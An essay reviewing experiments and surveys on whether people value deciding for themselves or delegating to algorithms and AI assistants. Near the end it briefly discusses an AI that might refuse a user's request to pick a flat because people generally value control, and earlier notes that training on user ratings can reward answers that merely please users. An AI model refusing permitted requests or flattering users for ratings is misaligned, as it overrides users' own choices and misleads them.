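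For example, suppose a correct forecast pays €10 if the participant makes it herself, and different lines of the menu offer different payments for a correct forecast by the algorithm. She is right 60% of the time and the algorithm 75%. Her own forecast is worth €6, so she should accept the algorithm once its correct forecasts pay more than €8. If she holds out until they pay €9.60, she is turning down forecasts worth up to €7.20 to keep one worth €6, which implies a $d$ of 1.20. (These figures are invented.)

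Overconfidence can also produce this result. Someone who thinks she is right 72% of the time values her own forecast at €7.20 and switches at the same point even if her $d$ is zero. The menu therefore measures total reluctance precisely, but not how much of it comes from a taste for control.

Telling some participants how accurate the algorithm was made them more willing to rely on it in choices where ceding control cost them more than trusting their own assessment. This suggests that part of the reluctance came from underrating the algorithm. But even the informed participants used it too little, and their remaining reluctance could come from either $o$ or $d$.

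People don't always resist handing decisions to an algorithm. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment, conducted with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate from the start to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to one designed to use their earlier choices to pick what they would have picked themselves, while avoiding obvious mistakes.

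That is surprising if people care only about getting what they want, because the second algorithm was designed to follow their tastes. Dissatisfaction with its choices wasn't the main reason for the difference. Perhaps people found the first algorithm easier to understand, or saw what they gained by using it. An algorithm that copies a person's own choices offers her little except saved effort. So even if an AI assistant learns its users' preferences well, that may not be enough to make them want to delegate to it.

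### Better results or the final say

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested how people weigh control against better results. Each participant compared an algorithm with a human expert. The researchers varied whether each offered good or poor results, and whether it decided and acted automatically or only made a recommendation that the participant could refuse.

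Two of the experiments were about investing, with a predicted return of 21% or 3%. In the first, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. In the second, they received £1 to invest and kept the proceeds. In the third experiment, participants imagined a dating service whose matches were 95% or 75% accurate. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how far each advantage moved the average rating towards the delegate that offered it.

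| Experiment | Better results from the algorithm / the human | Final say with the algorithm / the human |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined (211 people) | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Investing, real £1 (210) | 2.0 / 1.9 | No clear effect for either |
| Dating, imagined (210) | 1.3 / 1.2 | 1.7 / 1.7 |

(Schaap and colleagues give a total of 841 participants, but the three samples they describe add up to 631.)

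Participants had no clear overall preference between a human and an algorithm for investment decisions, and leaned slightly towards the human for dating decisions. In all three experiments, what the delegate offered mattered much more than whether it was a human or an algorithm.

Schaap and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that control was unimportant when people invested real money. With 210 people, the experiment had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing an effect of half a point, which is about the size of the effect for the algorithm in the imagined version. Still, any effect of control was much smaller than the effect of better returns.

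Control mattered far more in dating, but this doesn't show that people value it more for its own sake there. An investor and her adviser both want a higher return, so her approval adds little unless she knows something about shares. A dater knows things about her own taste that a matching service doesn't, and even a service that is right 95% of the time gives one person in twenty a bad match. Being able to refuse a date helps her avoid bad matches, so $B$ is larger in dating.

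The two kinds of benefit are also hard to compare because a 21% return is seven times a 3% return, while 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%. Better results might have counted for more in the dating experiment if the gap had been wider. The larger effect of control is easier to trust because the researchers described the final say the same way in every experiment.

Every participant in these experiments had to have a delegate, so the results concern the value of being able to override one. They don't show whether people want to make every decision themselves. Someone happy to approve an adviser's recommendation might dislike choosing every share herself, or might insist on it.

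### Letting an AI make a moral choice

Decisions about investing and dating mainly affect the person who delegates them. When a decision affects others, people may want to avoid responsibility for it, as they did when they delegated unappealing choices about other people's hotels and meals.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this in two online experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants chose between two donations to effective charities. The default was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice didn't affect participants' own pay, and the researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten.

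Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, half of them to an AI and half to another participant. The other participant's own decision would then apply to both people, so delegating to a person didn't burden that person with an extra decision. Participants who delegated never learned which donation went ahead, so they didn't face the prospect of regretting a particular result.

People delegated significantly more often to the AI than to another person. The first experiment, with 800 people, found this both when participants chose which donation to make and when they chose which one to "destroy". The second experiment found the same in a representative sample. By contrast, in the earlier research that Hüholt and Szech review, people mostly disapproved of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The people in that research often judged hypothetical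 cases as outsiders, whereas these participants could hand off their own decision.

In the second experiment, participants also rated how capable AI was of making moral decisions. They gave it higher ratings when they could delegate to it, particularly when a real donation was at stake. Hüholt and Szech think participants inflated their view of the AI to justify handing over responsibility. Participants had been told nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, so they could easily believe what suited them.

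We earlier split $d$ into the appeal of deciding, the expected regret and blame, and the effort. Handing a decision to an AI may be a particularly good way to avoid the blame. But these results provide little evidence about choice autonomy, since the choice concerned other people's children. Someone who gladly lets an AI choose between two charities could still refuse to let it choose her doctor.

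If wanting to delegate can raise someone's opinion of an AI, wanting to keep a decision could lower it. A manager who enjoys choosing her own staff might persuade herself that the hiring algorithm misses what matters about candidates. An experimenter who adjusted for her beliefs would then attribute her refusal to use the algorithm to distrust, even though her desire for control caused the distrust.

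### Which tasks people want to keep

Experiments cover only a few decisions, so researchers use surveys to compare many more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life and showed each person one random task from each area. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

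Respondents were most willing to hand over travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by learning, household management and personal finance. They were less willing to hand over work, physical health and creative tasks, which all averaged just under 2. Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51, and in 32% of those cases respondents wanted the AI to do nothing. Answers were most evenly divided on personal finance, with 19% at "none" and 17% at "the entire amount".

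*If AI can do it, it should* found a similar pattern in a smaller survey, of 17 science and engineering students. They readily accepted AI for repetitive and data-driven tasks but resisted it for personal and socially meaningful ones.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how strongly each factor predicted how much automation people wanted, holding the others constant. Every factor in the table except past use had a five-point scale.

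| Factor | Change in desired automation per point | Change from lowest to highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | +0.47 | +1.9 |
| Wanting the AI to lead when working with a person | +0.20 | +0.8 |
| Having used AI for the same task | – | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 | −0.3 |

Suppose one person trusts the AI one point more than her neighbour but is extremely worried about a less fulfilling life, while the neighbour isn't worried at all. The model predicts that she will still want slightly more automation, because her extra trust raises the prediction by 0.47 and her worry lowers it by 0.31. Once the model included the other factors, neither concern about privacy nor the task's importance to a person's identity made a clear difference.

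The large weight on trust doesn't necessarily contradict Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's view that control matters more than trust, because this kind of model can only explain why answers differ. If everyone had the same modest wish to decide for themselves, that wish would lower every answer equally and wouldn't appear in the table.

The small weight on fulfilment may also be an underestimate. Wanting an AI to lead is close to wanting it to do more of the task, and someone who worries about losing a fulfilling activity will probably want less of both. Holding one constant may therefore understate the worry's effect on the other. In any case, the question was about fulfilment rather than control, and someone who would hate to give up cooking might not mind who chooses the recipe.

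Respondents could also say what they would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $10 for a one-time service, and 29% of the answers were zero, rising to 44% for mental health and emotional support. Wheeler and colleagues discarded negative amounts, so readers can't tell from the data whether a person is indifferent to automation or would pay to prevent it.

### Help, approval and the last word

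Wanting an AI to do more of a task does not necessarily mean wanting to give it more authority. In the same survey, people who wanted some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that respondents often wanted an AI to do much of the work while a human kept the final decision. For example, one respondent wanted the AI to find suitable appointment times but ask before booking.

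The counts give weaker support for this conclusion. In 66% of the 2,156 usable answers, people asked the AI to assist or collaborate, and in 48% they asked it to carry out the task; some asked for both. They explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what it did in only 9% of answers. Some people may have taken the right to approve for granted, since the question was about how the AI should work. Others may not have thought about it, or not cared. People who wanted no automation, who may care most about control, never saw the question.

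Workers also seem to want considerable involvement. Wheeler and colleagues describe *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

That gap is hard to attribute to an intrinsic value of control. An accountant who wants to stay involved in preparing accounts may enjoy making the decisions, but she may also want to keep her job. She may know about awkward clients and missing receipts that the experts didn't consider. Her help may also improve the AI's work even when it isn't technically necessary.

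The surveys and the laboratory experiments also seem to conflict on whether people prefer to delegate to a human or an AI. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents, by 3.41 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, whereas participants in the hiring, forecasting and donation experiments were more willing to delegate to the AI. The human in the survey was someone who does the task for a living, while the human in the donation experiment was just another participant, so people may prefer an AI to a random stranger but prefer a good travel agent to both.

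The survey respondents also don't represent Americans in general. All had used AI before, 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. People with less experience of AI might want to keep more decisions for themselves.

### When wishes meet behaviour

What people say about control may not predict what they do when they have something to gain. In Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them*, Schaap says that people find algorithms frightening in public debate but drop their objections when they face a concrete choice. His investing experiments partly fit this, since having the final say had a small effect on imagined choices and no clear effect on real ones.

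RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports that players of strategy games delegated to AI more readily after it had earned them more money, and less readily after they had earned more by playing themselves. A fixed taste for control wouldn't produce this pattern by itself, but a player with a constant $d$ would still behave this way because each result changes her estimate of $B$.

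People in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted more automation for tasks they had already done with AI, but the reason is similarly unclear. Using AI may have made them more comfortable handing those tasks over, or they may have first used it for the tasks they least wanted to do.

The most natural evidence about AI agents would come from how closely people supervise them. A user can approve each step, interrupt when something looks wrong, or leave the agent to finish by itself. If users approved fewer steps as they gained experience, they might have stopped caring about control, but at least three other things could produce the same trend.

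One is skill. Experienced users give clearer instructions and know which steps tend to go wrong, so they can check less often and still catch most errors. They may even interrupt more than beginners do, because they notice more problems.

Another is the mix of tasks. Suppose a user always checks 90% of her agent's payments and 10% of its calendar entries. In her first month, half of its actions are payments, so she checks

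$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 50\%.$$

Later she also lets it run her diary, and only a fifth of its actions are payments. She now checks

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%.$$

Her supervision appears to have halved, although she treats each kind of action exactly as before.

Convenience can make a user's approval settings a misleading sign of how much she values control. Approving every step is tedious, so she may turn off approval requests even though she would like to keep an eye on the agent. Or she may leave them on and click "yes" each time without reading them. A record of her clicks would then suggest that she insists on control, even though she isn't using her right to decide.

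## From a preference for control to what people would endorse on reflection

A user's approval settings don't reliably show how much she values control over an AI agent now. They say even less about what she would want if she thought it over. The experiments suggest an argument that leads from people's behaviour to this reflective attitude:

1. Many people give up money to keep control.
2. They know what it costs them.
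3. If someone keeps a preference while knowing its cost, she would probably endorse it on reflection.
4. What holds for small, single decisions in a laboratory also holds for handing decisions to AI.

If all four premises are true, many people would, on reflection, want to keep making some decisions themselves even if an AI would make them better.

### Paying a price that is on the screen

There is good evidence that many people pay for control, though often very little. The average payment of 67 points in the experiment with two equally good lotteries wasn't due to a few extreme participants. When Freundt and colleagues left out the 30 people who accepted every price they saw and the five who always delegated, the average fell only to 58.

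The shapes experiment gave weak evidence for the second premise, that people know what control costs them, because participants only estimated how well they had delegated. The lottery experiment gives better evidence because participants saw the exact price of choosing before they decided.

However, a participant who knew the price may not have noticed that the two lotteries were equally good by her own standards. She may have paid 60 points because she thought one of them would turn out to be better. An experimenter could test this by telling her that an algorithm had matched the lotteries to her earlier choices, and then asking again what she would pay.

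### Choices that people take back

Economists normally assume that people choose what they prefer. In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, the economist Kirby Nielsen gives the example of a shopper who picks apples instead of oranges. It would sound crazy to tell her she had made a mistake and really preferred oranges.

But the shopper herself might say she had made a mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people a way to say this about their own choices. Participants first selected the general rules, or axioms, that they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with a financial incentive to answer honestly. They then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke a rule they had selected, they could reconsider.

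One of the rules was independence. Roughly, if someone likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, she should also like a coin toss between A and a third lottery at least as much as a coin toss between B and that third lottery.

The experiment also included control axioms, to check whether participants would accept any rule they were shown. Sixty percent of participants selected all six standard axioms, and 64.5% selected none of the six control axioms. On average, people selected about five standard axioms and fewer than one control axiom. Many then changed their lottery choices to fit the rules. In a 2019 working paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes.

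Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure for hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They showed 596 Cornell students which of their choices conflicted with the standard theory and let them choose again. On average, the new choices fitted all the axioms better except one, which involved a counterfactual reference point.

These results count against the third premise. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment knew the prizes and the odds of winning them from the start, yet many still changed their choices after comparing them with principles they accepted. So knowing the consequences of a choice doesn't ensure that someone will stand by it.

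The revisions may partly reflect social pressure, since people shown an inconsistency may assume they are supposed to remove it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both main ways of studying choice mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching", and that only a handful of experiments exist. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people kept violating an axiom even after reading arguments for it. Someone who persists after reading such an argument probably chose deliberately.

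### Has anyone tried this with control?

There seems to be no equivalent study of people who pay for control. Bartling and colleagues let principals in the delegation game revise their answers after seeing both lotteries, but didn't tell them that they were giving up money to keep the decision. Economists have extended Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to test whether people who violate axioms would delegate to someone who follows them. This concerns whether people want help being consistent, not whether they stand by a wish to decide for themselves.

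Part of the difficulty is that paying for control needn't break any axiom. Suppose someone pays 33 points to avoid letting a coin choose between two lotteries she likes equally. If she pays because she dislikes the randomness, she violates the independence axiom, which implies that the coin toss is as good as either lottery. If she had selected independence as a rule, she would then have a reason to call her payment a mistake. But if she pays because she wants to make the decision herself, she isn't being inconsistent, because independence is about which lotteries are better and doesn't cover who picks between them.

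An experimenter could instead offer participants rules about control, such as "I shouldn't pay to make a choice if I would be equally happy with either option" and "It is worth paying something to make my own decisions, even if the results are no better". Participants would say which rule they wanted to follow, then how much they would pay to choose between the lotteries. Anyone whose payment conflicted with their rule would be told so, and could change the payment, change the rule or leave both alone. Some participants would need to go through the same steps without being told of any conflict, to measure how many people change their answers anyway.

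Until someone runs an experiment like this, the third premise remains a guess, though a reasonable one for many preferences. Someone who knows a window seat costs £10 more, and pays for it on every flight, probably doesn't wish she wanted it less. But a smoker may know exactly what cigarettes cost and how they harm her health, and still wish she didn't want them. People who knowingly pay for control could have either attitude.

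People who reflect on the preference may also ask where it came from. If someone found that she wanted to choose only because she thought it made her luckier, she would have a reason to give up the preference. But the evidence on the illusion of control suggests that few people want to choose for that reason alone.

### Better off without the offer

Even if people endorsed their payments on reflection, the experiments couldn't show whether they would have been better off without the offer to delegate. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this the comparability problem.

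Suppose Anna and Beth each have a friend who is as good at picking restaurants as they are. The table shows what three situations are worth to each woman.

| Situation | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Her friend books a restaurant without asking her | 10 | 6 |
| Her friend offers to pick, but she picks herself | 9 | 9 |
| Her friend offers to pick, and she accepts | 7 | 7 |

Once they have the offer, both women would pay up to 2 to pick the restaurant themselves, so an experimenter would record the same $d$ for both. But Anna would have been happiest if her friend had just booked a table, while Beth would have hated not being asked. Anna dislikes leaving the choice to her friend only once her friend offers to make it, perhaps because accepting the offer makes her feel lazy.

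We can't use payments to tell Anna from Beth, because neither can pay for anything until somebody makes an offer. Asking them beforehand whether they would like an offer doesn't help either, since a woman who would feel lazy accepting it may feel just as lazy saying she would rather not be asked.

Researchers could instead assign people to the three situations at random and ask how satisfied they were. Botti and colleagues did something similar with their hospital scenarios. Students generally felt worse when they made the decision, but they still wanted to make it themselves. Someone would still have to judge whether the students' feelings or their wishes were the better guide to what they would endorse on reflection.

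The same problem arises with offers to delegate. An email program that offers to write every reply makes its user decide, dozens of times a day, whether to write her own messages. She may feel she has neglected her friends if she accepts, or resent the time it takes to write if she declines. She might have been happier without the button, but we could learn from her clicks only whether she prefers accepting the offer to declining it.

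### From one lottery to a year of delegating

The fourth premise extends results about small decisions to much larger ones. In several experiments, the value of control grew roughly in proportion to the stakes, which fits proportional growth better than a fixed sum, but the experiments cover only a narrow range of stakes. If control stayed worth 5% of a decision's value, someone renting a flat for £1,000 a month would give up about £50 a month to choose it herself. If it stayed worth the sum that online participants paid, she would give up about 5p. Freundt and colleagues also warn that the value of choosing may depend heavily on context, and that lotteries are just one context.

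Laboratory results are harder to apply to people who keep delegating decisions in daily life. Participants delegated one decision, or a series of similar ones, and the rest of their lives stayed the same. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day may hand over a little more each month, and the first decisions she gives up may matter less to her than later ones.

Suppose that making $n$ decisions a week is worth $10 \ln n$ to someone, apart from any effect on results. She makes 100 decisions a week, and an assistant that decides as well as she does would save her effort worth 0.15 on each. Giving up the first decision costs her

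$$10 \ln\frac{100}{99} \approx 0.10,$$

so she hands it over. Each further decision costs slightly more to give up than the one before, and she should stop when she has 67 left.

But she may get used to each new arrangement and go on assuming that a decision is worth only 0.10 to her. In that case she will hand over everything except her last decision. She saves effort worth about 15 and gives up control worth 46. If somebody had offered to take over all 99 decisions at once, she would have refused. (The figures are invented, and the result depends on her not noticing that the cost is rising.)

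A laboratory payment corresponds to the first step in this example. Even if we measured the payment accurately and the participant fully endorsed it, we would learn little about how she would judge the whole series.

Habit could also change what she wants. After a year of letting an assistant plan her meals, she may no longer care who plans them. If so, she has lost something she used to value, though she wouldn't now consider it a loss. A fuller account of reflection would have to specify whether her earlier or present standards count, and experiments can't settle that.

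### What users thought at the time and afterwards

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about how people later judge delegating to an AI. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user by leading her to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really hers, or to actions that didn't fit her values. The third kind is closest to delegation. For example, some users asked the chatbot what to write to a romantic partner, sent its text word for word, and came back for the next message.

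Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had actually acted against her values or made a value judgement that wasn't hers. In the larger sample, some people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot regretted it immediately. The researchers' summary includes remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

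The high and low ratings come from different conversations, not from the same people at two times, so they don't establish that people like handing over personal decisions until they see what happens and then change their minds. The low ratings also partly result from the method. The researchers often relied on a user's expressions of regret to judge that she had acted against her values, and somebody who has just expressed regret is likely to give a thumbs down. A user who sent the chatbot's message and was pleased with the result would not appear in this category.

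Observed regret was also rare. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. More than 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for such actions, so roughly one in fifty led to a recorded problem. The true share could be much higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

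Satisfaction afterwards doesn't prove endorsement either. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. They were satisfied because they hadn't discovered the error, so their ratings don't show what they would think if they knew the facts.

Developers who train AI systems on such ratings may therefore reward whatever pleases users at the time. Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which responses people prefer and tested it on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the responses the model scored highest made little difference to how often answers were disempowering.

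### What people want more control over

A June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults found that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* gives the share as 61% and reports that 57% thought they had little or no control over that use.

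These answers show that people want control over how AI is used, not that they want to make more decisions themselves. Someone may want a say in whether her bank uses AI to assess her loan, or whether her doctor uses it to read her scans, and still be glad to let an AI choose her holiday. Kennedy and colleagues also found that a majority were open to letting AI help with everyday tasks. This is compatible with wanting control, because people who decide when an AI helps them have control over its use.

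In many of these cases, people never handed over the decision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) gives the example of Formula 1 drivers who complained that AI in their new cars helps determine how the engine delivers power at critical moments. A driver may object mainly because he thinks he would win more races without the AI.

Many people also have instrumental reasons to worry about losing control. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 40% expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% expected it to make them better. Someone who wants to keep making decisions so that she stays good at it is protecting her future results, which belongs in $B$.

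Later surveys show that concern about AI and use of it can go together. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, that 20% used them for medical advice, and that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults concerned about AI*).

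Some people may be using AI in ways they wouldn't endorse, like smokers who worry about smoking but continue. There are also more ordinary explanations. The people who use chatbots aren't necessarily the people who worry about them, and someone can worry about what AI will do to society while finding it useful for her own questions. Survey respondents can also say they want more control without giving anything up, so we can't tell from their answers what they would sacrifice to get it.

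### Running the argument in reverse

The same argument applies to people who pay to avoid choosing. In the lottery experiment, more than a quarter did so, and they too knew the price. If people who keep a preference while knowing its cost are likely to endorse it on reflection, these people would probably endorse handing the decision over.

It isn't odd for people to choose to give up some control. A couple may agree that one of them will handle all the money, and the other may be grateful for forty years. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they point out that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. They also suggest that users' high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

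Conversely, some people who pay to keep control might reject that preference on reflection. For example, a manager might check every invoice because her first employer punished mistakes. She knows that it takes an hour each evening, and she would be glad to lose the desire to do it. Two earlier results fit this possibility. Smooth teams in the delegation game had about half the premium of individuals, and people who had tried adjusting an algorithm's forecasts were more likely than others to accept them unchanged afterwards. Neither result shows that anyone had rejected a wish for control, because the smooth teams selected themselves and people may have accepted the forecasts to avoid the hard work of adjusting them.

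It makes a large difference who would stand by their choices. In the lottery experiment, 53.8% of people paid an average of 184 points to choose, which contributed 99 points to the overall average. The 27.1% who paid an average of 119 points to delegate took away 32. Suppose that a share $k$ of the first group and a share $g$ of the second would stand by their payments on reflection, and that everyone else would pay nothing. If those who stood by their payments were typical of their group, the average would be

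$$99k - 32g.$$

| Those who paid to choose and would stand by it | Those who paid to delegate and would stand by it | Average value of choosing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 67 |
| Half | Half | 33 |
| All | None | 99 |
| A third | All | About 0 |
| None | All | −32 |

The experiment measures only the first row. Nobody knows $k$ or $g$, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be equal. Some people may delegate to avoid a responsibility they think they ought to accept, which would lower $g$, and others may keep decisions out of habit or pride, which would lower $k$.

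Delegating too much may be harder to correct than delegating too little. Someone who has kept too many decisions can start delegating at any time, but someone who has delegated for years may have forgotten how to compare pensions. This is a practical reason to be careful about delegating. But losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control over one's life. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go using satellite navigation.

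### What a request reveals about the person who makes it

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant, "Pick one of these five flats for me and send the application." If delegating is free and she has thought about it, she must expect to be better off that way, so

$$B + d < 0, \quad\text{or}\quad d < -B.$$

If she thinks the assistant's pick will be better than her own by 3, we can infer from her request only that $d$ is below 3. She could value choosing her own home quite highly and still ask the assistant to choose. If she thinks the assistant is no better at choosing than she is, $d$ must be negative, at least on this occasion. She may dislike choosing flats, or she may be tired, since $d$ includes the effort of deciding.

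Her request is still better evidence of what she wants than any average from an experiment. People differed widely in what they would pay to choose, and the questionnaires predicted little of that variation. If an assistant refused to pick a flat for her because people generally value control, it would be overruling the only person who knows how she feels about this decision.

But her request leaves some of her preferences unstated. She asked for a flat, and may be appalled if the assistant also chooses her broadband supplier. She told it to send an application, but may still expect to see its choice first because she didn't realise it would act within seconds. She also hasn't said whether she was glad to be able to delegate or would have preferred to choose a flat herself, as she always had.

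We may learn more from her later behaviour. If she moves in and gives the assistant a similar task again, she was probably content with the arrangement, although she may simply have got used to it. If she withdraws the application and picks a different flat from the same list, she may have learned that the choice mattered to her, or she may have found a problem with the flat itself, such as noise from a nightclub below.
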